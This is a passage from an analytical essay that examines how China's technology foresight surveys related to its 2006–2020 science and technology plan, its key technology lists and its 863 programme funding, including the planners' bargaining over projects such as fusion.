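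Artificial intelligence has since risen furthest from its place in these rankings. By 2016, the ministry's fifth foresight round included a prediction that robots would become as common as the internet. Hong (2025), in *Artificial intelligence driven information technology system restructuring and reconstruction*, compared a later Academy roadmap for information technology with about 15 years of events and found that several of its main judgements had held up. Hong also argued that major innovation in the rest of information technology was slowing, and expected artificial intelligence to reshape computing and networks over the following decade.

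## From the rankings to key technology lists and the 2006–2020 plan

### The 21 key technologies

The researchers reduced the 222 topics of the first survey to 21 national key technologies. Yang and colleagues, who reported the number in May 2004, explain that each technology combined several of the original topics, so the list covered more than 21 of them. If the average was four, the list would have covered 84 of the 222 topics, or more than a third.

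The researchers based their selection on several comparisons between indices rather than simply taking the topics with the highest importance scores. For example, they plotted each topic's effect on high-tech industry against its economic index.

The closest published guide to what they chose is a pair of lists that Tsujino and Yokoo took from the ministry's report on the same three fields:

| Field | Breakthroughs likely in China within 10 years | Core technologies likely to transform an industry |
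|---|---|---|
| Information and communications | next-generation mobile communications; next-generation networks; nanochips; Chinese-language information processing | system-on-a-chip; next-generation mobile communications; organic light-emitting displays; digital compression and coding |
| Biotechnology and life science | human functional genomics; biomedical technology; bioinformatics; proteomics; new crop species | medicines and vaccines; biocatalysts and genetic engineering; genetically engineered crops |
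| New materials | nanomaterials and nanotechnology | cheap high-performance steel; manufacture and measurement of materials |

The two lists have 18 different entries between them, close to 21, but these may not be the same selection. Neither list includes information security, network security, supercomputer design or 64-bit processors, although all four were among the ten most important topics. A ministry choosing national priorities would presumably want some technologies that China was likely to achieve, which the lists covered, and some that it needed, which the importance index covered.

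The ministry also wrote internal documents on "nationally important technologies", separate from its published reports on the six fields. Outsiders could therefore read the experts' ratings but not the selection officials made from them. Officials could also have considered the unpublished answers on national security when making that selection.

### The roadmap of 2007

After the third survey, the ministry compiled its first national technology roadmap. According to Li, the work moved from national needs to the strategic tasks that would meet them, then to the key technologies for each task, and finally to development priorities. Expert panels discussed the needs and tasks, and the researchers analysed the strengths, weaknesses, opportunities and threats of every candidate technology. The roadmap had 5 needs, 30 tasks and 90 key technologies. For each technology, it included estimates of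 China's research base, its gap with the advanced countries and the time needed.

The roadmap used the answers of 1,400 experts. Of these, 929 came from the first six fields, which leaves about 470 for the third survey, close to the number in each of the first two. If the nine fields had 794 topics, the ministry chose one key technology for every nine topics, a rate similar to that of 2004, when it chose one for every eleven.

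Li reports that the 11th science and technology plan "partly adopted" the results. This is puzzling because the ministry published that plan in October 2006 and compiled the roadmap in 2007. Perhaps the planners used an early version of the key technology list, or officials drew on the roadmap when they carried out the plan. Either way, the roadmap came too late for the 2006–2020 plan.

### How the government made the 2006–2020 plan

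Liu (2009) gives the fullest account of the planning in *Research Priorities and Priority-setting in China*, a study for Sweden's innovation agency that draws on interviews with unnamed participants. Several well-known scientists had written to China's leaders asking for a long-term plan, and the Communist Party's 2002 congress called for one. In June 2003 the government set up a leading group under Premier Wen Jiabao, with senior officials from 23 ministries and similar bodies.

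The group commissioned 20 strategic studies on subjects from energy and agriculture to research funding. Each study had to end with policy advice and proposals for priority projects. More than 2,000 scientists, engineers, officials and company executives took part. The government also held an international forum and opened a website for public suggestions. In August 2004 the premier said the studies had achieved their goals.

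In the next stage, which was closed, a small group from the government, the ministry's institutes and Tsinghua University spent about a year on the text and revised it 12 times. The State Council and the Communist Party's Politburo reviewed the draft in June 2005. The State Council found it too vague and asked for supporting policies on matters such as taxes and government procurement. Liu calls the whole process a "grey box" because the studies involved many people but their reports remain confidential.

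The dates of the surveys limit which results the planners could have used:

| Date | Surveys | Plan |
|---|---|---|
| 2002 | First survey begins | Party congress calls for a plan |
| June 2003 | First survey continues | Leading group commissions the 20 studies |
| January 2004 | Ministry publishes the first results | Studies continue |
| June–October 2004 | Researchers choose the topics of the second survey | Studies end in August and drafting follows |
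| November 2004–January 2005 | Experts answer the second survey | Drafting continues |
| June 2005 | Second survey is complete | State Council and Politburo review the draft |
| Autumn 2005 | Third survey begins | Officials write the supporting policies |
| February 2006 | Third survey continues | Government publishes the plan |

Only the first survey had results in time for the strategic studies. The second, on energy, resources and manufacturing, could have informed only the drafting group, which had about five months between the last answers and the June reviews. By then the studies had already proposed their projects. The third survey could not have affected the main choices.

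Tsujino and Yokoo point out that the three surveys cover most of the plan's 11 priority fields. The plan may have influenced the choice of survey fields, rather than the reverse. According to Liu, all 11 fields were already among the subjects of the 20 studies, which the leading group chose seven months before the ministry published any survey results. The ministry probably chose the fields of the third survey (agriculture, public safety, and population and health) to suit the plan. They match three of the plan's fields almost word for word, and the survey began after the leaders had reviewed the draft.

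### What Liu found about influence

One of Liu's interviewees said that the ministry's report on the first survey went to the leaders of the 20 studies, and that the plan's priorities were "quite consistent" with the report. Liu adds that President Hu Jintao mentioned technology foresight in a 2004 speech to members of the two national academies, and that the OECD considered China's foresight studies a useful input to planning. Liu concludes that foresight affected the choice of priorities.

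The delivery of the report is the most useful of these facts because it shows how the survey could have had an effect. It also fits the dates, but the only evidence for it is one anonymous interview. The president's speech shows that foresight had political approval, but not that any particular result mattered. The consistency is weak evidence because a plan with dozens of priorities would be consistent with almost any sensible list of important technologies.

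None of the first survey's three fields (information technology, biotechnology and new materials) had its own strategic study. They probably came mainly under a single study of "strategic high technology", although other studies, such as those on health and agriculture, would have covered parts of them. If the survey changed anyone's views, it most likely did so in the high-technology study, whose report is confidential.

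### What the plan contained

The official text, the State Council of China's *国家中长期科学和技术发展规划纲要 （2006━2020年）*, lists 68 priority themes across its 11 fields. These themes are groups of technologies with a clear task and a good chance of success in the near future. The 16 major projects rank above them. The text also lists 27 frontier technologies for the longer term, 18 questions in basic science and four large scientific research programmes.

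Part of the plan is unpublished and possibly secret. The published text lists only 62 of the 68 themes, none of them for defence. It also lists only 22 of the 27 frontier technologies and 13 of the 16 major projects. The three unnamed projects are probably military. Liu's list has 16 entries only because it splits three of the named projects in two, for example by counting crewed spaceflight and Moon exploration separately.

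Seven of the themes concern information technology and modern services:

- information support and large software for services such as finance and health care
- next-generation networks
- high-performance, trusted computers
- sensor networks and intelligent information processing
- digital media
- large flat-panel displays
- information security

The theme on computers included a supercomputer capable of at least a quadrillion (10<sup>15</sup>) calculations a second. "Intelligent information processing" had a fairly modest meaning, covering new sensors, barcodes, radio tags and the processing of data from several sensors at once. This is close to the survey topic on intelligent sensors.

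One of the frontier technologies was "intelligent perception", which included computing based on understanding natural language and moving images, recognition of people by their physical features, and Chinese-language information processing, the seventh most important topic in the survey. Another was intelligent service robots, which would help people in places not set up for robots, or do dangerous work. No published theme or frontier technology had "artificial intelligence" in its name, but these two covered much of the subject.

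The government soon funded intelligent perception through the 863 programme, a state fund for high technology that began in March 1986. *863计划信息技术领域2006年度专题课题申请指南* (2006), the programme's guide for applicants, cites the 2006–2020 plan as one of its bases and budgeted 126 million yuan for intelligent perception and advanced computing. About 51 million of that was for work now usually counted as artificial intelligence or closely related to it, including machine learning, speech, translation, image recognition and intelligent search. Most of the rest was for software and servers. The guide also budgeted 126 million yuan for self-organising networks, 90 million for information security and 60 million for virtual reality. These budgets do not follow the survey's ranking, in which information security was the top topic.

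### Survey topics and major projects

Because there were so few major projects, they are a better test of influence than the themes. The table below compares the 13 named projects with the 17 topics that scored above 90 for importance and four others that stood out in the survey.

| Survey topic | Standing in the survey | Major project |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system for networked computing; new integrated circuits; 64-bit processors; embedded microprocessors; system-on-a-chip | 8th, 9th, 10th, 13th and 15th in importance | Core electronic components, high-end chips and basic software |
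| Rapid tests for infectious diseases | 6th | AIDS, viral hepatitis and other infectious diseases (partial match) |
| Treatment of environmental pollutants | 11th | Water pollution (partial match) |
| Deepwater oil and gas equipment | 17th | Large oil and gas fields and coalbed methane (partial match) |
| Chips with features below 45 nanometres | a particular weakness | Manufacture of very large integrated circuits |
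| TD-SCDMA mobile phones | 5th for effect on high-tech industry | New-generation broadband wireless communications |
| Genetically engineered crops | level with the leading countries | New transgenic varieties |
| Large pressurised-water reactors | a research strength | Pressurised-water and gas-cooled reactors |
| Information security; network security | 1st and 2nd | none named |
| Supercomputer system design | 3rd | none named |
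| Next-generation network architecture | 4th | none named |
| Cheap high-performance steel | 5th | none named |
| Chinese-language information processing | 7th | none named |
| Water-saving farm equipment | 12th | none named |
| Human functional genomics | 14th | none named |
| Light alloys | 16th | none named |

Of the 17 most important topics, five clearly match a major project, and all five match the same one. Three others match a project in part, and nine match none. None of the five highest-ranked topics had a named project, though one of the three projects that the government did not name could cover information security.

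All nine topics without a project appear elsewhere in the plan. Information security, networks, supercomputers and farm irrigation each have their own theme or make up a large part of one. Steel does too, although its theme is mainly about recycling and energy use rather than better steel. Functional genomics comes under a frontier technology for finding drug targets. A topic without a major project could still receive money, since the 863 programme also gave priority to high-performance computers.

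Three of the 13 named projects concern large aircraft, Earth observation satellites, and crewed spaceflight with Moon exploration. The survey had no aerospace field, although its transport equipment sub-field could have included an aircraft topic. The survey therefore cannot explain the two space projects, and it probably cannot explain the aircraft project either.

The planners also did not follow the survey's ranking of fields. Energy came last in the survey, but the plan put energy, water and environmental protection first among its strategic priorities, ahead of information technology and biotechnology. The planners chose this order because they saw shortages and pollution as the main obstacles to growth.

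### Influence, shared origins or bargaining

The survey and the plan may match in chips, software, mobile communications and crops because they had the same origins. During 2001–2005 the civilian part of the 863 programme had six priority fields: information technology, biotechnology and agriculture, materials, manufacturing and automation, energy, and resources and environment. The survey of 2002–2005 had practically the same six. The ministry ran the programme, commissioned the survey and proposed the work plan for the 2006–2020 plan, and staff from its institutes helped write the text. Many experts probably took part in both the survey and the strategic studies, though nobody has published a comparison of the names.

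The major projects also show continuity with older programmes. The State Council's text lists crewed spaceflight among China's past achievements, so that project continued existing work. *China's Fifteen-Year Plan for Science and Technology* (Schwaag Serger and Breidne, 2007), an assessment by two Swedish analysts who had been based in Beijing, found "no radical departure from earlier strategies" in the plan. The experts and the planners could each recognise independently that China was weak in processors.

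The survey results do not explain all of the government's choices, some of which came from bargaining. The studies proposed far more priorities than the government could afford. Participants in high-level meetings agreed on principles for choosing among them, such as national need, effect on industry and cost, but Liu found that the final choices followed these principles only roughly. One interviewee said the priorities were the result of "bargaining".

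The best-documented case is nuclear fusion. China's part in ITER, the international experimental fusion reactor, was reportedly a candidate for the list of major projects. Around 2005, the physicist He Zuoxiu and about 40 other members of the Chinese Academy of Sciences wrote to the central government to object that fusion was expensive and had little hope of practical use. The project did not make the list, and He Zuoxiu thought the government had dropped it to save face for the academics. China joined ITER in 2006 anyway and committed 10 billion yuan, about as much as a major project. Fusion also stayed in the plan as a frontier technology.

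A campaign to improve the public's knowledge of science had a similar outcome. One of the 20 studies proposed it as a major project, and 11 members of China's political advisory body supported the idea. The ministry replied that there would be a separate programme, which the State Council published a month after the plan. In both cases people argued about cost, status and who would run the work, and Liu does not mention anyone citing a survey score.

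Bargaining and expert advice are compatible, because a department asking for a project can cite a high survey score. The survey may well have helped chips and software in this way, because its results came early enough and agreed with what the ministry already wanted. Steel is a harder test of the survey's influence. The experts had ranked it first for its effect on traditional industry, and the results were available before the studies ended, but the planners gave steelmaking one of 68 themes and no named major project.
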